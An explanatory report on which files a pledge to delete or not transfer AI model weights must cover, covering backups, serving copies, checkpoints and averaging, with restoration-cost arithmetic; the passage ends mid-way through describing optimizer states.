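# Which files a pledge to delete or not transfer AI model weights must cover

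## What model weights are and why a pledge must name more than one file

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. They determine the network's output for a given input. On disk, a chatbot or an image generator is mostly a long list of these numbers, and anyone who has the list and ordinary software for running it has the model. Governments, courts and companies that want to delete a model or keep others from getting it therefore focus their promises and orders on the weights.

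However, the weights are seldom stored in only one place. Developers save them many times during training, copy them onto the machines that run the model for users, compress them, and build other models from them. Any of the resulting files may let its holder recover a model that someone has promised to destroy.

### How training produces the weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes a model as a program that applies a series of mathematical operations to its input. Engineers first design the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, and write it in code. The output is largely meaningless until training gives useful values to the weights, which make the results of some operations count for more than others. The agency called the trained weights valuable intellectual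 property because architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, which may be much easier than training new weights.

In simplified terms, a language model is given a stretch of text at each training step and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program measures the error in the prediction, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would have raised or lowered that error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens. The final values come only from this computation, and nobody can write them down from an understanding of the model.

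Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much else. Later training, called post-training, makes it useful. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods: fine-tuning on worked examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

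Later training can improve a model's abilities considerably. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, predicted text almost equally well after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). But Shen, Li and colleagues note in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) that reinforcement learning, a form of later training, always starts from a pre-trained (base) model when used on language models, because a network with random weights would almost never earn a reward to learn from. The base model is therefore valuable in its own right, and a pledge that names only the finished model does not cover it.

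### Counting the computation

Pre-training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper by researchers at OpenAI. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the factor of 6 covers a forward and a backward pass. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about twice as many.

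The example from here on is a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Training would take about 350 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The finished model, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one ordinary disk drive. A real developer would use more computation for later training, but we treat 1.2 × 10^26 as the total to keep the arithmetic simple.

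The example model is dense, meaning it uses every weight to process every token. Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from model training, points out that total parameter count is a misleading measure of the computation needed to train these models. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also has one trillion parameters, so its weights at 16 bits would fill the same 2 terabytes. But it uses only 32 billion of them per token, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts its pre-training at 15.5 trillion tokens. Using active parameters in the formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, a fortieth of the example's, so file size is a poor guide to the computation used in training.

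The example is large by the standards of late 2026, but realistic. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026). The example also takes a fairly large amount of computation to train. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan said most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train.

### Two kinds of pledge

A deletion pledge is a binding promise or order to destroy the model it names, called the covered model. A court or regulator may impose one on a company that trained on data it had no right to use, and the parties to a lawsuit may write one into a settlement. Two states might exchange pledges in a treaty about models they both consider too dangerous to keep.

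A non-transfer pledge is a binding promise or order not to give the covered model to others, though the holder may keep and use it. Companies make such promises to customers and business partners, and states impose such orders. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, as published in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models to any recipient in any country, or to transfer them within a country. Between states, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose something close to a non-transfer pledge as a means to other ends. If strong security keeps the weights from leaving a data centre, inspectors can monitor every running copy of the model by monitoring that building. They add that governments cannot rely on goodwill because some may see a strategic advantage in cheating.

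Deletion and non-transfer pledges need the same list of files, but a deletion pledge must account for what the holder could rebuild from the files that remain, while a non-transfer pledge must account for what the recipient could build by combining the transferred file with everything they already had. Suppose a company has adapted a freely downloadable base model, and the changes fit in a file of a few gigabytes. Anyone who has downloaded the base model can combine it with that file to get the complete adapted model, but the file is useless to someone without the base model.

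### What a training run and a service leave behind

An artifact, in what follows, is any stored data that comes from training, modifying or running a model. A training project typically leaves these:

- intermediate checkpoints, snapshots of the weights that the program saves at intervals during a run;
- optimizer states, the running quantities that the program needs, besides the weights, to resume a run;
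- the base model, and often a further checkpoint at the end of each later stage;
- fine-tuned variants, models that someone made by training an existing model further;
- adapters, small sets of added weights that change a base model's behaviour and do nothing without it;
- deltas, files that hold the difference between the weights of two models;
- training records, such as code, settings, logs and the order of the data.

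A running service adds its own:

- serving copies on the machines that answer users, often in pieces spread over many chips;
- backups, which storage systems may make automatically and keep at another site;
- copies in the hands of cloud providers, customers and other partners;
- quantized versions, which store each weight in fewer bits;
- pruned or partial versions, which lack some of the weights;
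- caches of intermediate results from users' text, which contain no weights.

One project can produce most of these. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained a base model, trained separate specialists from it for mathematics, coding and other fields, and then trained a single unified model to imitate the specialists. The released model stores most of its weights in 4 bits, and the serving system keeps caches on disk. An order to delete "DeepSeek-V4" might be read as covering only the unified model, though each specialist is a working model in its field and the base model is the starting point for all of them. Smaller projects also produce several models. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses checkpoints that the developers of the open model OLMo 2 released after every stage of training, which amount to four complete models.

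### Restoration cost

Files as different as these need a common measure. Restoration cost, R, is the computation needed to get the covered model's abilities back from whatever the holder has kept, as a share of the computation that trained the model:

R = (computation to restore) / (computation to train)

This measure is specific to this report and is not a legal term or a standard metric in the field. For a holder who must repeat the whole run with the same method, R = 1. At R = 0.01, the example needs 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which the 10,000 chips finish in 3.5 days instead of 350.

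Shen and colleagues trained small chess models on recorded games and then on puzzles, and their results illustrate intermediate values of R. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. If a developer followed those splits, then destroyed the finished model but kept the version from just before reinforcement learning, R would be between 0.05 and 0.32. These shares may not hold for a language model of the example's size.

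Computation is a natural unit here partly because outsiders may be able to detect it. One goal Scher and Thiergart examine is checking that known data centres are not conducting a large training run. A holder who faces R = 1 has to carry out such a run, which inspectors might catch. Someone with a file whose R is near zero can restore the model without a large run, so this kind of monitoring would not reveal it.

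R assumes, among other things, that the holder still has the training text or something as good. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly public recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. The runs used at most 10^19 operations and were scored on fairly easy tests, so the exact ratio may not carry over to large models. Still, a developer who destroyed a carefully filtered dataset along with the model, and had to use an older public one, could need several times the computation that R suggests.

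R also leaves out skill and money. Lambert observes that complete post-training at the frontier is fast becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes. A leading laboratory and a thief who hold the same base model have the same R, but perhaps only the laboratory has the skill and money to post-train it.

Time is a harder problem, because better training methods can lower R even for people who kept no files. The startup Magic (2026), in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, reported matching DeepSeek's largest V4 base model with about a fiftieth of the operations. The comparison covers how well the models predict unseen text, so it doesn't establish what they could do after further training. If the same gain applied to the model in the example, R would be 0.02 for someone starting from scratch. A leftover file with R = 0.1 would then no longer be worth keeping, unless the new method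 also reduced the computation needed to restore the model from it. A threshold written into a pledge today may therefore mean something different in three years.

The phrase "the covered model's abilities" also needs a test to define it, and the choice of test can change the answer. Judged by pre-training loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its reasoning model o3. But on Anthropic's index of abilities, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, Radar Digital reports. Anyone who used loss to decide whether a restored model had caught up with o3 would say yes too early. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Scher and Thiergart work, writes in its *Summary* of their report that the science of evaluation is still at an early stage and that abilities are outpacing the tests. Anyone drafting a pledge that relies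 on restoration cost would have to name the tests and the scores that count as restored, and accept that both will become outdated.

None of these difficulties arises in the simplest case, where a copy of the finished weights survives. Suppose the developer in the example destroys the serving copies, every checkpoint, the optimizer states, the training data and the code, but overlooks one 2-terabyte copy of the finished weights on a backup drive. Engineers can restore the model by copying the file to suitable machines and running it with standard software or code they rewrite. Copying takes 27 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second, and the model needs no further training or training data. If an engineer checks that the model works by having it write a million tokens, at two operations per weight per token, the check takes 2 × 10^18 operations, so R is about 0.00000002.

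That calculation does not include the number of files destroyed. R for a collection of files is at most the R of its most useful file, so destroying ninety-nine of a hundred complete copies leaves R unchanged. R for the collection can also be lower than R for any single file in it, since someone can combine two halves of the weights from separate drives into a whole model.

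## Complete copies in backups, serving systems and partners' hands

Copies of the finished weights start to multiply as soon as training ends. When the example model completes its last step, the training program writes 2 terabytes to the cluster's storage, usually as a few hundred files of a few gigabytes each. Disks fail often in a large cluster, so the storage system may keep two or three copies of each file on different machines, or split the file into, for instance, fourteen fragments, any ten of which are enough to rebuild it. The weights are therefore already spread over many disks, even though an engineer sees them as one folder.

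Administrators may also take snapshots. A snapshot records which disk blocks make up each file at a given moment and stops the system from reusing them. If an engineer later deletes the weights, the file name disappears from the folder, but the blocks stay on the disk until the snapshot expires. Off-site backups store the same data in another building, often under another team's control.

### Copies inside the developer

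*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, lists five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service and customers' own premises. Each may have its own copy. RAND also warns of stray copies, such as backups the security team doesn't know about, researchers' local copies, and temporary copies that nobody remembered to remove. RAND's examples come from other industries. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment, and in 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, the size of nineteen copies of the example model, including backups of employees' workstations.

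RAND sets out five levels of security. At the second, developers keep weights off laptops and either block unauthorised copying or regularly search the network for copies. The third is the first level at which they confine the weights to a few centrally managed locations where employees cannot simply make another copy. A developer below that level might be unable to give a complete list of its copies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on security at AI companies, puts the leading ones at roughly the third level. That judgement is about their security as a whole, so it doesn't establish that any of them has such a list.

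The number of people who can make a copy matters too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that many people have access to the weights because training takes an immense effort from many teams. For its third security level, RAND recommends that at most 20 people be able to copy the weights, 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Real laboratories may far exceed these limits. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about them, with some wanting access cut to the low tens and others thinking such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. One obstacle to restricting access is that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users the full weights.

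### Copies on serving machines

Running a model for the public can add far more copies of its weights than training it does. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights on serving machines, explains that a service has to spread over rented chips, shared data centres and distant locations, and that it runs the same finished weights for millions of requests.

DeepSeek's account of its service allows a rough count of the complete copies a serving system holds. Its V3 and R1 models are mixtures of experts, with 256 experts (separate blocks of weights) in each layer. One kind of serving unit reads users' prompts and another writes the answers. A reading unit has 4 machines and a writing unit has 18, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* adds that each chip in a reading unit holds 9 experts per layer and that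 32 of the unit's experts are duplicates. The unit's 32 chips therefore hold 288 experts per layer, which equals the 256 originals plus the 32 duplicates. Each reading unit thus contains one whole model, split across its chips, and each writing unit must too, since it runs the same model. A service with ten units of each kind would occupy 220 machines and hold 20 complete copies in memory.

Unlike memory, disks keep their contents when the power goes off. In a set-up guide for SGLang, a program for serving models, the server loads the model from a folder and keeps a cache folder on the host machine's disk. If the operators also put the model folder on every machine's own disk, so that a crashed server can restart quickly, the 220 machines hold 220 further copies. Shutting down the service would remove only the 20 copies in memory and leave those on disk.

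Some proposals would make the inventory much shorter. Scher and Thiergart's plan to keep weights inside closely monitored data centres would leave only a few sites to list. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites for running trained models under the highest of its five security levels. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needs, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth in importance. If a model could run only inside such modules, counting modules would come close to counting copies. But Scher and Thiergart warn that security that can withstand the most capable states could take many years. A pledge signed before then has to deal with the copies that ordinary serving produces.

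### Copies with partners, customers and evaluators

OpenAI said in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models only to its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Even that restrictive policy left two companies with the weights. OpenAI then announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that three nuclear weapons laboratories share. By August 2025 Venado was running o3 on a classified network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The weights had travelled there in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to the journalist Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026),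 quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

A customer with its own "instance" of a model doesn't necessarily have the weights. Sandia Lab News reports that in 2024 Sandia, another of the three laboratories, set up a separate instance of ChatGPT in its own section of Microsoft's cloud. The weights presumably stayed on Microsoft's machines, under Microsoft's control. An inventory has to record who controls the disks, which is seldom clear from a product's name.

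Cloud marketplaces also hold copies of model weights. Poolside, an AI developer, states that its models are stored encrypted in a deployment account on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which customers use many companies' models. AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* explains that Bedrock customers can copy customised models between regions, and that a customer who receives a shared model must copy it to a region before using it. With a few clicks, a customer can therefore create a copy in another country without it appearing in the developer's own records.

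Outside evaluators can do much of their work by sending the model questions, without having a copy of it. Security testing may involve more access. At its third security level, RAND would give an outside team of test attackers any access they request that helps them test another part of the system. For evaluations between rival states, Scher and Thiergart discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. The evaluator then never sees the weights, but the test site may still contain an encrypted copy.

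Access can also spread beyond the people a partner was supposed to give it to. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Access to a model is much less than a copy of its weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Even if weights were stolen, the developer could not list the stolen copy.

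### Forms that a search by file name would miss

An investigator with a list of all these places might still miss most of the copies if they searched each one for the model's name or for files of about 2 terabytes.

Serving software cuts weights into shards, pieces sized to fit the hardware. The default setup in vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running that model with an open-source serving program, spreads the model's 671 billion parameters over eight chips, or about 84 gigabytes each at one byte per weight. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300*, the weights can also fit in the memory of two newer chips. One model may therefore exist in two pieces at one site, eight at another and 144 at a third. In the eight-chip version, no chip has a complete layer, because each holds strips of some matrices and a share of the experts. Operators sometimes save the shards to disk to speed up the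 next start. Anyone who has the full set can rejoin them without retraining the model.

Engineers also convert weights from one file format to another. The numbers stay the same, but their labels, order and grouping may change, and so does the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes. Compiling goes further. A compiler combines the weights with the instructions for running the model and produces an "engine" tuned to one type of chip, often with several operations merged into one. The engine may run only on that chip and be awkward to turn back into an ordinary weights file, but its holder has no need to turn it back, since it already runs the model. (Some tools can also build engines without weights, so the file type alone settles nothing.)

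Security measures can also make copies harder to recognise. CloakLM obscures how the weights are laid out in a chip's memory to hinder thieves. RAND mentions fake copies that raise an alarm when opened, and most employees would not know which copies were fake. An inspector might mistake a decoy for the real weights and miss the actual copy on another server.

Encryption makes the 2 terabytes look like random data, but anyone with the key can recover the whole model from it. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, short enough to write on a slip of paper. RAND recommends encrypting stored weights even at its lowest security level, so stored copies should normally be encrypted. A holder who wants to treat an encrypted copy as harmless has to show that nobody can get the key, which is difficult because companies design their key systems to keep keys from being lost. RAND's experts described people in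 operations, legal departments or law enforcement who have emergency access, sometimes to every key. RAND rules out any way of recovering a key only at its highest security level.

The last form is splitting the weights into pieces that are useless alone. In the simplest method, the holder generates 2 terabytes of random bits and flips each bit of the weights where the matching random bit is 1. The holder then stores the result and the random bits in separate places and deletes the original. Each file on its own is random noise and contains no information about the model, however much computing power someone applies. Flipping the same bits again restores every weight exactly and takes almost no computation. Cryptographers have more flexible versions, called secret sharing, in which any three of five pieces, for example, are enough to restore the weights.

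A random split differs from cutting the weights in half, where each half still contains real weights. Each file from a random split is noise on its own, so two custodians can each truthfully say that they have only noise. R is 1 for either file alone and practically zero for the pair. A definition that tests files one at a time will therefore cover neither.

### Why backups usually get an exception

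Deletion clauses in ordinary contracts often exempt backups and let them expire on their normal schedule, because removing a single item early can be difficult or impossible. Backup software commonly packs data from many systems into large archives, compresses them and stores identical blocks only once. To remove one item, an administrator may have to unpack and rewrite an archive that hundreds of other systems depend on. Many companies also make their backups impossible to alter for a fixed period so that a network intruder can't destroy them.

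Some data-protection regulators accept a similar arrangement. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office lets an organisation put personal data "beyond use" when it cannot delete the data immediately. The organisation must not use the data or give others access to it, must keep it secure, and must commit to deleting it when that becomes possible.

For personal data this is usually a sensible compromise, because one customer's record in an old archive is of little use to the company, which would have to restore the archive to read it. Weights are different because they are valuable and quick to restore. Suppose the developer of the example model keeps daily backups for 30 days and monthly ones for a year, and deletes the model from all its live systems on 1 March. The monthly backup from the end of February still contains the whole model and will last until the following February. Until then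 the developer can restore the model with about half an hour of copying, and a developer who gave up a valuable model under pressure has a strong reason to want it back. Putting the backup beyond use adds little here, because it relies on the developer's promise not to use a model it had already promised to destroy.

The practical objection to deleting backups is also weaker for weights. Personal data is scattered through databases, emails and logs, whereas a finished model is a small number of very large files whose location the developer ought to know. If administrators keep those files in a separate backup set, they can delete the set without touching anything else. Deleting weights from a shared archive is harder, but with enough labour and money administrators can copy out the other data and destroy the archive. Deletion can also be incomplete where a system stores identical blocks only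 once, because a hundred copies of the weights may share one set of blocks, which remains until the last reference to it is gone.

How much a delay in deleting backups matters depends on the pledge's purpose. If a court wants a company to stop profiting from a model trained on data it had no right to use, a backup that expires in 30 days may be tolerable, since the company could hardly sell the model again without someone noticing. Two states that both fear what a model can do cannot rely on noticing a violation, because the other side could secretly restore the model on the 29th day, copy it, and let the backup expire on schedule.

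### Who is bound when someone else has the copy

If OpenAI promised to destroy o3, that promise alone would not oblige Microsoft or Los Alamos to do anything. What OpenAI could demand of them would depend on its agreements with each. A developer that rents storage can usually delete its own files through its account, but the cloud company deletes its replicas and backups on its own schedule. A customer who received weights to run on its own premises may have a right to keep them unless the licence lets the developer recall them. An inspector would need a security clearance to check for copies at Los Alamos.

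Court orders reach somewhat further than contracts. A US federal injunction binds the parties, their agents, and others who have notice of the order and act in concert with them. A cloud company that stores files on a developer's instructions might well be bound, but a partner that lawfully received its copy years earlier and uses it for its own purposes may not be.

A government can legislate for everyone on its territory, so a US pledge could in principle cover OpenAI, Microsoft and Los Alamos at once. Copies abroad are harder to cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 export rule, now defunct, tried to control them by regulating the places and companies that held the weights. One exception let companies from a list of approved countries keep controlled weights in certain other countries without a licence if the storage facility met set security guidelines. Cloud providers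 that helped certain foreign-headquartered customers train a covered model were also expected to ask whether the customer meant to export it. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

A developer that pledges not to transfer a model's weights does not break the pledge if a partner that already has them passes them on, unless the pledge also makes the developer responsible for the partner's copy.

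## Intermediate checkpoints, optimizer states and training records

A developer that destroyed every copy of the finished weights would still have the earlier versions of the model, optimizer files and logs that the training run produced. A few of these are almost as valuable as the model itself, while others are useless until someone combines them.

### Why runs save checkpoints, and how many survive

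Training programs save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. The chips in a large run work in step, so one broken chip can stop the whole job. Without a saved state, the developer would have to start again. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the infrastructure company Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips.

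The Young–Daly formula is the standard way to balance the time spent saving checkpoints against the work lost at each failure. It sets the interval between saves at T = √(2δM), where δ is how long a save holds up training and M is the average time between failures. Lablup studied a cluster that used 480 chips to train Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. A save took about 18 seconds and a session ran for 56 hours on average before a failure, so the formula gives an interval of 45 minutes. During the main phase, the operators saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes. If the example's 10,000 chips also took 18 seconds per save and had a failure every four hours, the formula would give 12 minutes, and 350 days of training would produce 42,000 checkpoints.

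Intervals between checkpoints vary widely in practice. DeepSeek's engineers typically saved every five minutes, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 30 minutes or 100 steps as usual intervals for saving to remote storage. The system it describes saves after every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. It writes to the memory and solid-state disks of the training machines and backs up each piece on another machine. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, with small, frequent saves in the memory of nearby machines and full saves in remote storage. Anyone who searches only the official checkpoint folder will miss these local saves, and after the last step of a run the newest of them contains the finished weights.

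Engineers also go back to old states when no hardware has failed. Of the incidents that Wan and colleagues logged over three months, 17% were restarts that engineers chose to make, usually to change code or data. Sometimes they went back a few steps to check that new code gave the same results as the old.

The number of checkpoints that survive depends partly on storage. The Solar Open run saved 523 in 55 days, at about 1,295 gigabytes each, or 677 terabytes in total. Stored data grew by about 510 terabytes over the same period, mostly because of checkpoints, so the operators may have kept around three quarters of them. The 42,000 checkpoints in the example would take up hundreds of petabytes, and the developer would surely delete most of them during training.

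Researchers also keep some checkpoints for study. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses the Pythia family of open models, which has 154 public checkpoints per model. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the developers of OLMo 3 7B released a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens, for a total of well over a thousand. The Swiss model Apertus 8B has one for every 210 billion tokens, or about 70. Companies that keep their weights private rarely disclose how many old checkpoints they have.

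### What a late checkpoint is worth

For an intermediate checkpoint, R is roughly the share of training that came after it. A checkpoint at 80% of the example run took 0.8 × 1.2 × 10^26 = 9.6 × 10^25 operations to produce, just under the 10^26 threshold that some export rules use. Finishing the run takes the other 2.4 × 10^25 operations, so R = 0.2. The 10,000 chips would need 70 days to do this, which is still a large run that inspectors might notice. For a checkpoint at 99%, R is only 0.01.

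*Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes training a model with 120 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. At 20 trillion tokens, 80% of the way through, the engineers switched from a broad mixture of text to mostly high-quality sources and began to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. A checkpoint from that point lacks the last fifth of the training computation and the effect of the best data, so someone who holds it needs that data, or something like it, to finish the model properly.

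Training runs also have side branches. NVIDIA's engineers tried switching to more precise arithmetic at 19 trillion tokens and trained on to 20.6 trillion to see whether the model's accuracy improved. It didn't, so they dropped the idea. For Nemotron 3 Nano, a smaller model in the same family, they redid the last 100 billion tokens of a 25-trillion-token run to test new datasets, and gained a point or two on some coding tests. Such a redo produces a complete model about as good as the official one. An order that covers "all checkpoints of the run that produced the model" could miss it, because the official model wasn't trained from it.

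### Averaging checkpoints instead of finishing the run

The figure of 0.2 assumes that the holder has to do the rest of the training, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that simple arithmetic can replace some of it.

A high learning rate makes fast progress but leaves the weights jittering around a good solution. Developers therefore usually lower the rate towards the end, a phase called decay or annealing. In one popular schedule the rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and then decays. Averaging removes the jitter in another way. An engineer takes several checkpoints from the constant phase and averages them, weight by weight. (Merging models that developers have fine-tuned for different tasks is a separate technique.)

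Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show how the two methods are related. Take a checkpoint θ0 and the next two updates, g1 and g2. The later checkpoints are

θ1 = θ0 − g1

θ2 = θ0 − g1 − g2

and the average of all three is

θ0 − (2/3)g1 − (1/3)g2.

The first update counts for two thirds and the second for one third, much as if the learning rate had been falling. With more checkpoints, these shares fall in smaller steps, and an engineer can imitate other decay curves by weighting the checkpoints unequally. The match is only approximate, because under a real decay the model would have had different weights by the second step, so g2 would have been different.

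Researchers at ByteDance tested the idea in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025). They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They then split the run into two branches, keeping the rate constant in one and decaying it in the other, and trained each on 250 billion more tokens. Averages of checkpoints from the constant branch scored well above both branches early on, and about the same as the decayed branch later. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, averaging raised the score of a model with 100 billion parameters from 54.3 to 61.6.

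The ByteDance team also averaged checkpoints from inside the decay phase, for models of up to 150 billion parameters, and this result matters more to someone who holds leftover files. Averages from early in the decay did about as well as the model at the end of it, and sometimes better. Suppose this held for the example, with the decay taking up the last fifth of the run and "early" meaning the first quarter of the decay. Averaging checkpoints from between 80% and 85% of training would then produce a model as good as the finished one. The R of those checkpoints would fall from 0.15 to almost zero, since averaging ten of them takes only about 2 × 10^13 operations.

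Tian and colleagues ran a longer experiment, starting from a model with 16.3 billion parameters (1.4 billion active) that had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They trained two branches from it, each on 400 billion tokens from a high-quality dataset. The branch with a normal learning-rate decay scored an average of 62.67 across a large set of tests. The constant-rate branch scored 63.95 after its checkpoints were averaged, and it still led after both branches received identical fine-tuning (64.07 against 62.90).

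Both branches trained on the extra 400 billion tokens, however, so averaging replaced the decay but not the additional data. In a further test, Tian and colleagues started decay runs of 100 billion tokens at five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, and compared each with an average of four recent constant-rate checkpoints. The averages closely tracked the decayed models. This test is the better guide to what someone could do with old checkpoints alone, but it covers only a short decay without a switch to better data.

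In NVIDIA's tests, the best checkpoint average beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points over 12 benchmarks while the learning rate was constant. The gap narrowed once the rate began to fall, and by the end they scored almost the same. In trials on the smaller Nano design, averaging beat actual learning-rate decay with windows of about 500 billion tokens, but showed no advantage with windows of 1 or 1.5 trillion. A holder of Nemotron checkpoints from just before the 80% mark could therefore improve them by averaging, without further training, but would probably still need to train on some of the last 5 trillion tokens. R would be between zero and 0.2, but nobody has published an experiment that measures it more precisely.

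A holder needs only a few checkpoints and little skill to benefit from averaging. Tian and colleagues compared ways of averaging checkpoints over the same stretch of 80 billion tokens. The last checkpoint alone scored 60.33, two checkpoints averaged together scored 62.77, and eight scored 63.78. Much of the gain from the second checkpoint came from one of the five groups of tests, language modelling, where the score rose from 65 to 80. In the other four groups, it added between 0.6 and 1.9 points. The exact averaging method matters little. Tian and colleagues got slightly better scores by weighting the checkpoints unequally, while *Extra-Merge* (2026) found that a plain average gave the lowest error of the simple methods it compared. A retention rule of "delete everything but the last two checkpoints" would therefore leave enough for a useful average.

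Some developers now make their released models this way. Ant Group trained Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, at a constant learning rate throughout. According to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the final model in this series is the average of 32 late checkpoints chosen by validation score. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model averaged from the last six checkpoints, saved 25 steps apart, with more weight on the recent ones. NVIDIA did fully decay the learning rate, but still chose an average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens as its final base model.

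In these cases the finished weights were computed as a sum and never existed at any step of training. If Ant Group deleted the finished Ling-1T base model but kept the 32 inputs to the sum, it could compute the same weights again. One of the example's chips could do the arithmetic in less than a second once the files were loaded. Each input is also a nearly finished model. An order to destroy "the final checkpoint" would be hard to apply here, because the last checkpoint of the run and the released model are different files.

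### The checkpoint just before post-training

The last checkpoint before post-training is the base model. Its R, measured in computation, is the share that post-training uses, as with the chess models of Shen and colleagues.

But a base model may already pass the tests that a pledge uses to define the covered model's abilities. Before any post-training, NVIDIA's base model solved 85% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and 79% of those in HumanEval. Ling-1T's base model scored 83% and 90% on the same tests. If a model counts as restored once it reaches scores like these, R for the base model is zero. If the test is instead whether the model can work for an hour as a software agent, the base model will probably fail until someone trains it further. NVIDIA trained its model further with supervised fine-tuning and three stages of reinforcement learning, which included practice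 in 21 environments.

The boundary between pre-training and post-training has also moved, because developers now add worked reasoning to the late part of pre-training, often called mid-training. Ant Group compared base versions of its small model Ling-mini-2.0 trained with and without this data. On AIME 2025, a demanding mathematics competition, the version with the data scored 44% and the version without it scored 2%. *Every Activation Boosted* reports that the advantage lasted through the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed. So a base model from 2025 may have abilities that an older one would have gained only in post-training, and two companies may use "base model" for different kinds of files.

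There can be several such files. After the learning-rate decay, NVIDIA trained its model on 51 billion more tokens so that it could handle very long documents. The checkpoint saved just before this step had been trained on all but 0.2% of the tokens, although long documents take more compute per token than short ones.

A base model differs from a finished chatbot mostly in behaviour, since it doesn't reliably follow instructions and hasn't learned to refuse harmful ones. For a court that wants a company to stop selling a chatbot, the base model is therefore a lesser substitute. Two states worried about a model's knowledge of weapons should be more concerned about the base model, because it has that knowledge and hasn't been trained to withhold it.

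### What an optimizer state contains

The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns measured errors into changes in the weights. Most developers of large models use Adam or its close variant AdamW. For every weight w, Adam keeps two running quantities, m and v. At each step it computes the gradient g, which shows how the error would change if w rose slightly, and then updates all three numbers:

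m = β1·m + (1 − β1)·g

v = β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²

w = w − η · m′ / (√v′ + ε)

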